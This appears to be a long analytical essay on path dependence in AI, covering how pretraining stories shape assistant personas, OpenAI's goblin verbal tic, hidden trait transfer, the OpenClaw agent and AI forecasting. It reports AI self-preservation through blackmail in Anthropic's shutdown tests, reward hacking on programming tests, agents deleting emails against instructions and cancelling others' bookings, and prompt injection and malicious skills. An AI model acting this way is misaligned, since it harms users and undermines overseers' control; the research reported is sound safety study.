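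The argument works only if post-training includes situations in which the two characters act differently. If the bad character would give the same polite answers in every training conversation, those conversations provide no evidence against it. It is then still four times as likely as the good one, and the model behaves differently only in situations that training left out. Another reader made a similar point in reply to Hubinger in the discussion of *the void*, saying that many different characters could pass through post-training without misbehaving, and that what the model has read may determine which of them it becomes. Vivek Hebbar doubted that training works like an orderly weighing of evidence, and thought Hubinger's argument reduced the worry by only about half.

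### The blackmail tests

Anthropic has since described what looks like such a gap in its own training. In 2025 it tested models from several companies by giving them access to a fictional company's email. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) retells one case, in which Claude Opus 4 discovered that an executive about to shut it down was having an affair and used this to blackmail him. In the worst results, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the scenario was meant to provide something vivid to describe to policymakers.

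In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of Claude's misbehavior in the staged test. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without email or other tools. They concluded that Claude treated the test's instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story probably would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was tied to the Claude character.

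Researchers also trained models on invented stories in which an AI behaves well. Misconduct fell even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. In the largest version, which combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the improvement from this kind of training lasted through reinforcement learning.

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reproduces a public statement in which Anthropic said it believed the original source of the blackmail was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The experiments don't establish this, because good stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it. A direct test would be to train a large model without the hostile stories and see whether it still resorted to blackmail. Tice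 and colleagues' filtered model is the closest equivalent and gives the claim some support, but it was small and wasn't tested for blackmail. The model may instead have learned the idea from thrillers, in which cornered people often blackmail someone.

The evidence on how to stop the behaviour is better. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test. The average rate across three kinds of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing, it fell to 3%. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well and used only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the near-copies of the test.

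According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. However, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations. The later models' perfect scores are more convincing because those models did not train on such scenarios. But their training changed in many ways at once, so the stories account for only part of the improvement.

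### Human characters have an influence too

*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that stories with no AI in them also change how an assistant behaves, so developers can't concentrate only on stories about AI. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, the helper responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. In later conversations on other subjects, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of cases after a user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, it gave rude users harmful advice in 0.9% of cases.

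The assistant can even pick up preferences that no character states. In another set of stories, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they liked or disliked the work. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, Kimi-K2.6 then chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories in which the helpers seemed to like the work, 16% after stories in which they seemed to dislike it, and 43% after neutral stories.

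Characters who resemble the assistant have the most influence on its behavior. In one experiment, polite, helpful people had an odd habit in half the stories, and dismissive people had a different one in the other half. The assistant showed the helpful people's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive people's about 10%. It also copied helpers linked to elite universities more than twice as often as otherwise identical helpers linked to less famous ones.

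*Story Imprinting* notes that its findings may conflict with the persona selection model, since stories about other people are not evidence about the assistant. The two are compatible if the language model estimates what the assistant would do partly from what similar people do. But the researchers gave these stories to finished models all at once, undiluted by other text, so it is unknown how much a few such stories matter among trillions of tokens.

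### Silence, filtering or better examples

One possible response is to write less about dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues' filtered model gives a rough idea of how much this could achieve. Removing nearly all text about AI reduced misaligned choices after post-training from 34% to 28%. A more selective filter might do better, since this one also removed favourable descriptions. But one author keeping quiet would make almost no difference, and even widespread voluntary silence would leave decades of films and novels in place and deprive researchers and the public of warnings they need.

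Sam Marks, who later co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, made two further objections in the discussion of *the void*. First, whatever a model read in training, a user can always tell it something that makes people look like its enemies. Second, developers sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake, such as when a model passes a programming test by writing the expected answers into the code. A model rewarded for cheating learns that the assistant cheats, even if it has read about many admirable machines.

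Filtering is more practical than silence, because a company can do it alone. But a model that has never read about a danger may handle it badly, and may learn about it anyway once it is in use. The blogger janus argued in the same discussion that safety that depends on ignorance is fragile. Punishing a model for mentioning Sydney, for example, might teach it to hide what it knows, and later models might then learn that assistants hide things. janus would prefer to train models to discuss Sydney openly and explain how they differ from it. Filtering may still be useful for narrow subjects, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

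Adding good examples has the best evidence behind it. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, it worked much better than filtering. Half a billion tokens of examples in the last 1% of training were enough to bring misaligned choices after post-training down to 9%, and adding filtering lowered that only to 7%. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by only two to four percentage points. Many of the documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so they discuss the danger openly.

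Nobody yet knows what makes a good example. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and it worked much less well than plain descriptions of AI in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's stories did help, perhaps because its models are larger or because the stories explain why the characters act as they do. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the characters' resemblance to the assistant also matters.

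The assistant's character is less locked in than a railway's gauge because a developer can add examples so late. One company can change its assistant's character without waiting for the others, even though the old text stays on the web. But Marks's point about rewards still applies. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their stories to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. A loop inside one company's training process can also spread a habit that nobody chose.

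## The goblin habit: a feedback loop inside one company's training

From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Nobody at the company had intended this. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward designed for one optional personality in ChatGPT.

### A reward for playful language

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the words may still have been rare, and the company wasn't very concerned.

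The creatures became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. This personality, "Nerdy", told the model to be a playful mentor who uses humour to puncture pretension. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

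The instructions could explain some of this, but OpenAI also suspected its training. During reinforcement learning, an automatic score rewards the better of several answers to the same task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may not have favoured the words themselves. Either way, the model learned to use the words more.

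### How the loop works

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. The company rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word. The model then uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate them and so makes it even more likely to use the word.

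A hypothetical example shows what each part of the loop contributes. Suppose that 2% of answers mention goblins, that these answers are 1.5 times as likely as others to become training examples, and that the model copies the resulting mix exactly. The share rises to 3% after one round, 13% after five and 54% after ten. If the reward stops favouring goblins after the fifth round, the share stays at 13% because the model keeps imitating its own earlier answers. Reducing the share therefore requires cleaning the data as well as removing the reward.

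### How the habit left the Nerdy setting

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. To see whether the habit had spread beyond them, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins and gremlins during training, both with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the instructions started much lower. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test, because some other part of the training could have raised both rates.

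Experiments on small open-weight models confirm that such transfer can happen. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that always included the word "goblin", each time with one fixed set of instructions. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with only the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", later mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers with that instruction and in 51% with others. The habit tended to spread less when the training instructions moved the model further from its usual character. For a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the mention rate after training was 62 percentage points higher with that prompt than with others.

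On that evidence, most of the goblins should have stayed in the Nerdy setting. Earlier training may explain why they didn't. Zhao and colleagues found that sycophancy taught with special instructions spread further to other settings when the model had already learned the goblin habit without such instructions. They measured sycophancy by how often the model confirmed users' wrong answers, and the gap between the setting where it learned to do this and other settings fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. OpenAI's models go through many stages of training, so new habits may spread more easily in them. The comparison is loose because the small models imitated finished examples, whereas OpenAI's model first learned its habit from rewards.

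### Why GPT-5.5 still had it

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched in April without a Nerdy option, yet it used the words more than its predecessor. Its fine-tuning examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. A further search found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

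OpenAI's staff noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress it. The instruction forbids talk of these animals or any others unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports. The public learned of the instruction from code that OpenAI had posted online, where it appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. The instruction does not change the model. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the model to talk about goblins again.

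The November check had measured the increase without finding its cause. Investigating then might have given OpenAI about four more months, although its account doesn't say when GPT-5.5 began training. Once the model was trained, the expense of retraining it would have far outweighed the harm of a few unwanted goblins, which makes this second-degree path dependence in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms. The lock-in was limited to that one model, because OpenAI controlled the reward, the data and the training of the next model. If the habit had been dangerous, the same delay would have left the company to choose between retraining an expensive model and relying on a written instruction.

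### Does early training determine the final model?

The goblin case shows that an event in one stage of training can affect later stages and later models. In 2022, AI safety researchers proposed a distinction between high and low path dependence in machine learning. When path dependence is high, small differences early in training can lead to models that behave quite differently, so early checks and corrections are valuable. When it is low, training produces much the same model despite such differences. Early corrections then tend not to last, but one laboratory's safety results are more likely to hold for another's models. The researchers did not know which description was more accurate.

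The order of training data leaves a trace in a model's weights. Training moves each weight a little towards the value that suits the current text. Suppose one weight starts at 0, a step on source A moves it 10% of the way to 1, and a step on source B moves it 30% of the way to −1. A followed by B leaves the weight at −0.23, but B followed by A leaves it at −0.17, because the second step starts from a different place. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) used the weights of trained models to identify which of two sources had come first, and was right in 92% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

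The trace fades with further training. In the example, one more step on A shrinks the gap from 0.06 to 0.054. High path dependence would require more, such as separate solutions that further training doesn't bring together.

Larger models seem less sensitive to such differences. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models trained identically except for random choices. The models' predictions first became more similar, then diverged, then slowly became more similar again. This last stage was faster in larger models and never occurred in the smallest. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared training on texts in random order with training on them in three orders based on linguistic measures. All the models went through the same phases of learning, and larger models differed less from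 one another.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found a more lasting effect. Some of their models spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish and the second half mostly on English. Even at a billion parameters, these models ended up worse at predicting English than models that had started with English. The models that started with English had also read much more of it in total, so order may explain only part of the gap. Harwani and Zheng reply that each half was long enough for learning to largely level off.

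All these studies used models that are small by current standards, and most measured how well or how similarly the models predict text. Two models can make almost identical predictions on average and still differ in a rare habit. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that the strength of human-like cognitive biases varied moderately with the random choices made in training, even among models fine-tuned on the same examples.

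Personas offer a more direct way to study character. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had a model write as an evil character and as a harmless one, and recorded the average difference in its internal activity, called a persona vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity while it writes makes its answers more evil. In Olmo 3, the method already worked after 0.22% of pretraining. The vector found then could still push the finished assistant towards evil answers, although it changed considerably during later training. In a second model, Apertus, most of the early vectors for evil had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

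Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining, especially its earliest stages, is the natural place to intervene. Their results don't establish this, because a feature can appear early and last even if different early text would also have produced it. Almost any large collection of human writing contains villains, so a model would probably learn to represent evil whatever order it read the texts in. To show path dependence, researchers would have to change the early text and find a different character at the end. The closest experiment, by Tice and colleagues on writing about AI, suggests less path dependence, because good examples in the last 1% of training were enough to greatly improve the assistant's choices.

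### Traits that pass through generated data

The goblin habit spread through training examples that mentioned goblins, but other traits may pass from model to model through text that never mentions those traits. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a second copy on them. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

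The same method transmitted worse traits. When the numbers came from a model trained to write insecure code, the student gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of harmless models, although the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on correct solutions to school mathematics problems instead of numbers gave such answers about 8% of the time.

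These hidden signals worked reliably only when teacher and student had started from the same model, or from closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If a teacher takes one small training step towards some goal, a student with the same starting weights that takes a small step towards imitating it will also move towards that goal, or at least not away from it. This holds whatever text the student imitates. The proof does not establish how far the student moves, so the effect could be negligible in practice.

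Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is often an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their tests on open-weight models, the transfer from teacher to student disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the system prompt. One model that had learned from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty prompt, compared with 9% before training. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies to the GPT-4.1 results.

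Hidden transfer is therefore real but fragile, and nobody has shown that it matters in a leading company's full training process. If it does, word filters won't stop it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a model with a preference for a certain animal paraphrased ordinary text. Training on the paraphrases raised another model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the transfer occurred even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Deleting every example with a goblin in it might likewise not remove the whole habit. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained from the start on the filtered data.

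### What would make another habit harder to catch

The word "goblin" is easy to search for, and OpenAI's employees found the habit funny enough to report. The forum post *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that most side effects of rewards will be harder to see, such as changes in how often a model uses its tools, how sure it sounds or how it frames an ambiguous question. It infers that rewards probably spill over far more often than anyone notices. This is plausible, but one noticed case can't show how many others were missed. The post also treats the goblins as evidence for the mechanism behind fears of an AI that fills the world with paperclips. They do show a reward affecting behaviour where it was never meant to apply, but the model began using a word more often rather than pursuing a goal.

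Subtler habits are hard to detect because each instance can look reasonable. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the text needs at that point. Finding one therefore requires fairly comparing many answers with other writing for the same purpose. OpenAI could compare GPT-5.1 with earlier models that rarely mentioned goblins. If every earlier model had shared the habit, there would have been no sudden rise to notice.

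A company can also try to keep habits from spreading without knowing what they are. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for changes in how it answered when it had no special instructions. In the Llama model, goblins then appeared in 64% of answers with the training prompt but only 6% with other prompts. In a separate test, a small model learned to cheat on programming problems by writing its own passing tests. The penalty cut cheating from 42–55%, depending on the prompt, to at most 0.2%, and the model still became better at programming. But because the penalty preserves a model's earlier behaviour, it would also preserve any bad habits the model already had.

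## OpenClaw: a hobby project that became widely used in weeks

OpenClaw is a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a person's own computer. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, built it as a hobby project and released the first version in November 2025. It attracted little notice for two months, but by 3 March 2026 it had more stars (public bookmarks) than any other software project on GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

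### What the program does

The user connects OpenClaw to a separate language model, such as Claude or a GPT model, and gives OpenClaw access to files, email and other accounts. The user then sends requests through a messaging app like WhatsApp or Telegram. OpenClaw passes each request to the model, which replies with an action, such as searching the inbox. OpenClaw performs the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next action. This repeats until the task is done.

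The program can also start work without a request. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the agent keeps its memory in text files that it and the user can both edit, and one of these files sets when the agent checks connected services. Add-ons called skills extend what it can do. They are mostly written instructions for a particular kind of task, and anyone can publish one on ClawHub, the project's public directory.

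### From prototype to foundation

Steinberger had spent 13 years building a company that made PDF software. He said he made the prototype because he was annoyed that no such tool existed, and that it took him one hour. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, counts it as his 44th AI-related project since 2009.

Willison (2026) traced the program's names through its public code history. It began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and by 19 December it was presented as a personal AI assistant. It became Clawdbot in January, Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic objected to a name so close to Claude, and OpenClaw on 30 January.

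A post on the technology forum Hacker News drew attention to OpenClaw in late January, and the project had 2 million visitors within a week. By early February it had more than 145,000 stars on GitHub. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site on which only AI agents were supposed to post. It grew to over 1.5 million agent accounts, and some observers took the agents' manifestos and musings about consciousness as signs of a conspiracy against humans. Willison called most of it "complete slop" and thought the bots were acting out science fiction from their training data. Some owners may also have told their agents what to write.

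The attention OpenClaw drew nearly led Steinberger to delete it. He was handling its legal and security problems himself when scammers briefly hijacked his accounts. On 15 February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would pass to an independent foundation. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would keep supporting the project. The foundation opened in July as an American nonprofit and hired the project's first full-time staff.

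### How much of the attention turned into use

The table's star counts come from *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) for 3 February, Willison for 15 February, and *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) for the later dates.

| Date in 2026 | Stars | New stars per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | 140,000 | |
| 15 February | 196,000 | 4,700 |
| 24 February | 224,000 | 3,100 |
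| 3 March | 251,000 | 3,800 |
| 24 March | 335,000 | 4,000 |
| Late April | 360,000 | under 1,000 |

Growth slowed in February and picked up again in March. Li and colleagues attribute the March rise to a "lobster craze" in China, named after the project's mascot, during which traffic from Chinese internet addresses grew about fifteenfold in a month. They suggest that each wave of adoption helped bring about the next, which is plausible. But without a starting figure, the growth rate doesn't show how many people in China used the program, or for how long.

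A star takes one click and stays in the count unless the user removes it, so the total would barely fall even if everyone stopped using the software. Figures for actual use are much less certain. Li and colleagues cite outside trackers that put OpenClaw at more than 3 million monthly users and 500,000 running copies in April. That would be about six users per copy, which is odd for a personal assistant, so the two numbers probably measure different things. In July, OpenClaw announced that 4.5 million new "claws" were appearing every week. It didn't define a claw or say how many were still running a week later, so this figure can't be converted into a number of users.

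The directory of skills gives firmer evidence. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared copies of it taken on different dates. The directory held 33,399 skills on 20 March and 65,175 on 22 June, a gain of about 350 a day. Over the next three weeks it gained only about 130 a day. The most downloaded tenth of skills accounted for 47% of all downloads, while half of all skills had 515 downloads or fewer. The slowdown shows that the rush to publish skills had passed, but it is weaker evidence about people who had already installed what they needed.

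By late August interest had clearly declined, though a smaller group of committed users remained. In China, the headline of 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) called the program a "lobster" that had nearly gone cold. TechSpot found that the remaining users mostly gave it narrow, routine jobs, such as watching an inbox for important messages. But development was still very active. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, had 933 contributors and contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted.

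### What fed the growth

The technology publisher O'Reilly points out that none of OpenClaw's parts was new. Programmers had long known how to schedule tasks, store notes and connect software to messaging apps. An earlier agent, AutoGPT, had attracted a similar rush of GitHub stars in spring 2023, but it got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up large bills, and people soon abandoned it. By early 2026, models could use several tools in a row and recover from mistakes, so the same idea worked well enough to keep people interested. O'Reilly also credits the messaging apps, which let people use the agent without learning a new program.

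Better models and a convenient design can't explain on their own why Clawdbot took off when it did, because it had both for weeks beforehand. Li and colleagues link the take-off to the new name on 29 January and the features released with it, including ClawHub. But most of the more than 114,000 stars that Willison had counted by the start of February must have come before the change of name, even if the project then gained stars at the peak rate Li and colleagues report, about 17,000 a day.

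OpenClaw's popularity then drew more people to it. GitHub displays each project's stars, and news coverage of OpenClaw's record growth brought in visitors who added more stars. Salganik and colleagues' music experiments showed the same process on a small scale. Journalists also covered Moltbook and the Mac Mini computers that sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents.

Skills formed a slower feedback loop, in which each new skill made the program useful to more people, and more users gave programmers a reason to write more skills. This loop can't have started the surge, since an early audit of ClawHub found only 2,857 skills, and 63% of those listed in June dated from March and April. It may have helped keep growth going once the first excitement faded. It is impossible to say how much each of these causes contributed, because most of them came within a few days of one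 another.

In the announcement quoted in mfiguiere's *Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI to Work on AI Agents*, Steinberger wrote that he had never expected his "playground project" to succeed as it did. His 43 earlier projects are better evidence that he couldn't have planned its success, since none of them had done anything similar.

### One man's settings on everyone's computers

The first version ran on a Mac and took instructions from its owner's phone. It had broad access to the machine, which was reasonable because its only user was the programmer who had built it. New users gave it the same access unless they knew enough to change it. According to O'Reilly, the default settings accepted connections from other computers without a password. Security researchers found 135,000 copies of OpenClaw that anyone on the internet could reach, more than 15,000 of which had flaws that would let an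 attacker run commands.

The underlying problem would remain even with a password. Li and colleagues describe the danger of letting one agent see private data, read text from strangers and take action. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, so it may obey an order hidden in the email. Binns reports that a researcher demonstrated this on OpenClaw within days of the project becoming famous.

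ClawHub added another risk because it did not require anyone to check a skill before others could install it. In the early audit, the company Koi Security judged 341 of the 2,857 skills, about 12%, to be malicious. Later investigations raised the number to 1,184. Li and colleagues argue that the features that made OpenClaw easy to adopt, such as open publishing and wide access to the computer, also caused its worst weaknesses.

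Agents also did damage without any attacker. In February, Summer Yue asked her agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost that instruction. It began deleting emails and kept going when she messaged it to stop, so she had to run to the computer to stop it. In August, a user in Australia asked his agent to get him a place in a gym class. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations, and it removed someone ahead of him on the waiting list.

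### How companies and governments responded

Large companies quickly offered similar functions. On 24 and 25 February, about a month after the surge, Anthropic introduced ways to control its coding agent from a phone and to schedule recurring tasks. Both were more restricted than OpenClaw. Willison found that he had to approve every new action on the phone, and scheduled tasks ran only while the computer was awake with Anthropic's app open. By August, Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* called such functions "ubiquitous".

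Nvidia released a version of OpenClaw with a more secure environment for running the agent, and Microsoft used OpenClaw's code in Scout, a business agent with added security controls. Tencent assigned full-time staff to the project's security and to ClawHub. In March the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks because of security concerns, while several local governments in China were announcing support for businesses based on it.

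OpenClaw's security improved more slowly than its popularity grew. Volunteers were still managing the project when Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* described its difficulty in choosing between remaining an experiment and becoming a tool that companies could rely on. OpenClaw later acknowledged that the volume of work had outgrown both the program's foundations and its release process. The project published 106 releases in 230 days, then stopped for nearly seven weeks to rework both.

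Version 2.0 hides passwords from the model, shows where an add-on comes from before installation and can limit the agent to certain folders. But it leaves sandboxing, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, switched off by default. A safer default was technically possible, since a small rival called NanoClaw had offered one by February. However, a researcher told Fortune (2026) that greater access makes these agents both more interesting and more dangerous, and a sandbox would block some of the tasks people install them for. Turning it on for everyone could also break existing users' setups, and the number of setups at risk grew as more people used OpenClaw.

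ClawHub's automatic scanners don't make up for this. Xiong and Zhang found that its three scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills that all three had checked. Two people with security experience then reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught about 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files could be verified, and a skill that needs a closer look isn't necessarily malicious. Still, users can't safely treat a clean scan as approval, and 78% of skills had no stars or comments to help them decide.

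### Would a personal agent have taken off anyway?

By early 2026, some personal agent was probably going to become popular, with or without OpenClaw. AutoGPT had shown three years earlier that people wanted one, the parts were available, and the models had become good enough. Others had also had the idea. The AI Corner reports that after OpenClaw became famous, people accused Steinberger of stealing it and sent him links to similar projects he had never seen. Those projects had not spread, which suggests that OpenClaw's success depended on something besides the idea, perhaps execution or luck.

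The many similar programs that exist now are weaker evidence. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) treats OpenClaw as one example of a broad class of agents, but it surveyed them in March, after the surge. Several, with names such as ZeroClaw and PicoClaw, are obviously responses to OpenClaw. Anthropic's February features are stronger evidence because a month is a short time to design and release them from scratch, although OpenClaw's success may have sped up their release.

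The form in which people first used such an agent was much more contingent. A large company would have worried about its reputation, as Google did with its chatbot, before releasing an agent that reads email and runs commands. Anthropic's restrictions give an idea of what its version would have looked like. Steinberger, who had no such business to protect, gave the code away and allowed broad access from the start, so very many people tried a powerful agent before anyone had worked out how to make one safe.

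Users are not strongly locked in to OpenClaw itself. It stores its memory in ordinary text files that they can take elsewhere, and many have already moved to rival products. Steinberger could not have withdrawn the program by deleting it in February, because its licence lets anyone copy and change the code and, as with open-weight models, nobody can recall the copies. Deleting it would mainly have removed the one place from which an ordinary update could give most users a safer default.

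## The record of AI forecasts: what was foreseen and what was not

Since 2021, forecasters have often underestimated what AI models would soon be able to do and overestimated how quickly companies and jobs would change as a result. They have predicted broad trends, measured over many tasks, better than particular skills or events.

### Forecasts about mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of high-school math competition problems. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, scored 50.3% in June 2022. The forecasters correctly expected a large improvement, but it took ten months instead of the roughly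 four years they predicted.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. One question was whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters put the probability at 2.3%, and the AI experts put it at 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score.

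About one in 43 events given a 2.3% chance should happen, so a single miss proves little. But both groups also expected much lower scores on MATH and other benchmarks than AI systems achieved. The superforecasters may have relied on a habit of predicting little change, which usually works in politics.

### What a time horizon measures

Benchmarks such as MATH stop being useful once models solve nearly everything in them. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed a measure without a fixed maximum, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

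METR pays experienced professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

A model with a time horizon of two hours still fails at many tasks that a person can do in two hours. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they come with complete instructions and a computer can check the answers. The people METR times are new to each project, so an employee who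 knows the code would usually be faster.

The measure also depends on knowing how long a task takes a person. Extrapolating the trend in time horizons can't predict when AI will prove an open conjecture, because nobody knows how long a person would need.

### How well the trend held

In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that figure had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about six hours by November 2026, after 2.9 more doublings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been right that growth would remain exponential, but its estimate of the horizon would have been 4.5 times too low. At the current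 rate, the horizon grows by that factor in about eight months.

Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings, or one every four months, which doesn't quite match the new doubling time. Some difference is normal because METR fits its trend to many models, not just the first and last. But the two figures also come from different tests. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with a set of 228. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although growth in recent years looked faster on the new tasks. By May, the best models were succeeding at so many tasks that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and in November it added much longer tasks.

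Some forecasters had expected even faster growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) said he had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would produce a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The increase happened, but GPT-5's horizon was little more than a quarter of that length. Others expected a slowdown. In early 2026 the post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing. Growth had not slowed by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold a year.

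Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to tell a good prediction from a bad one. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. By November the highest measurement was 27 hours, close to the forecast Cotra had abandoned. The February estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weak grounds for such a large change. However, Cotra had doubted that METR could write enough long tasks to measure the true figure, and the November result may still be too low.

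### From a doubling time to a date

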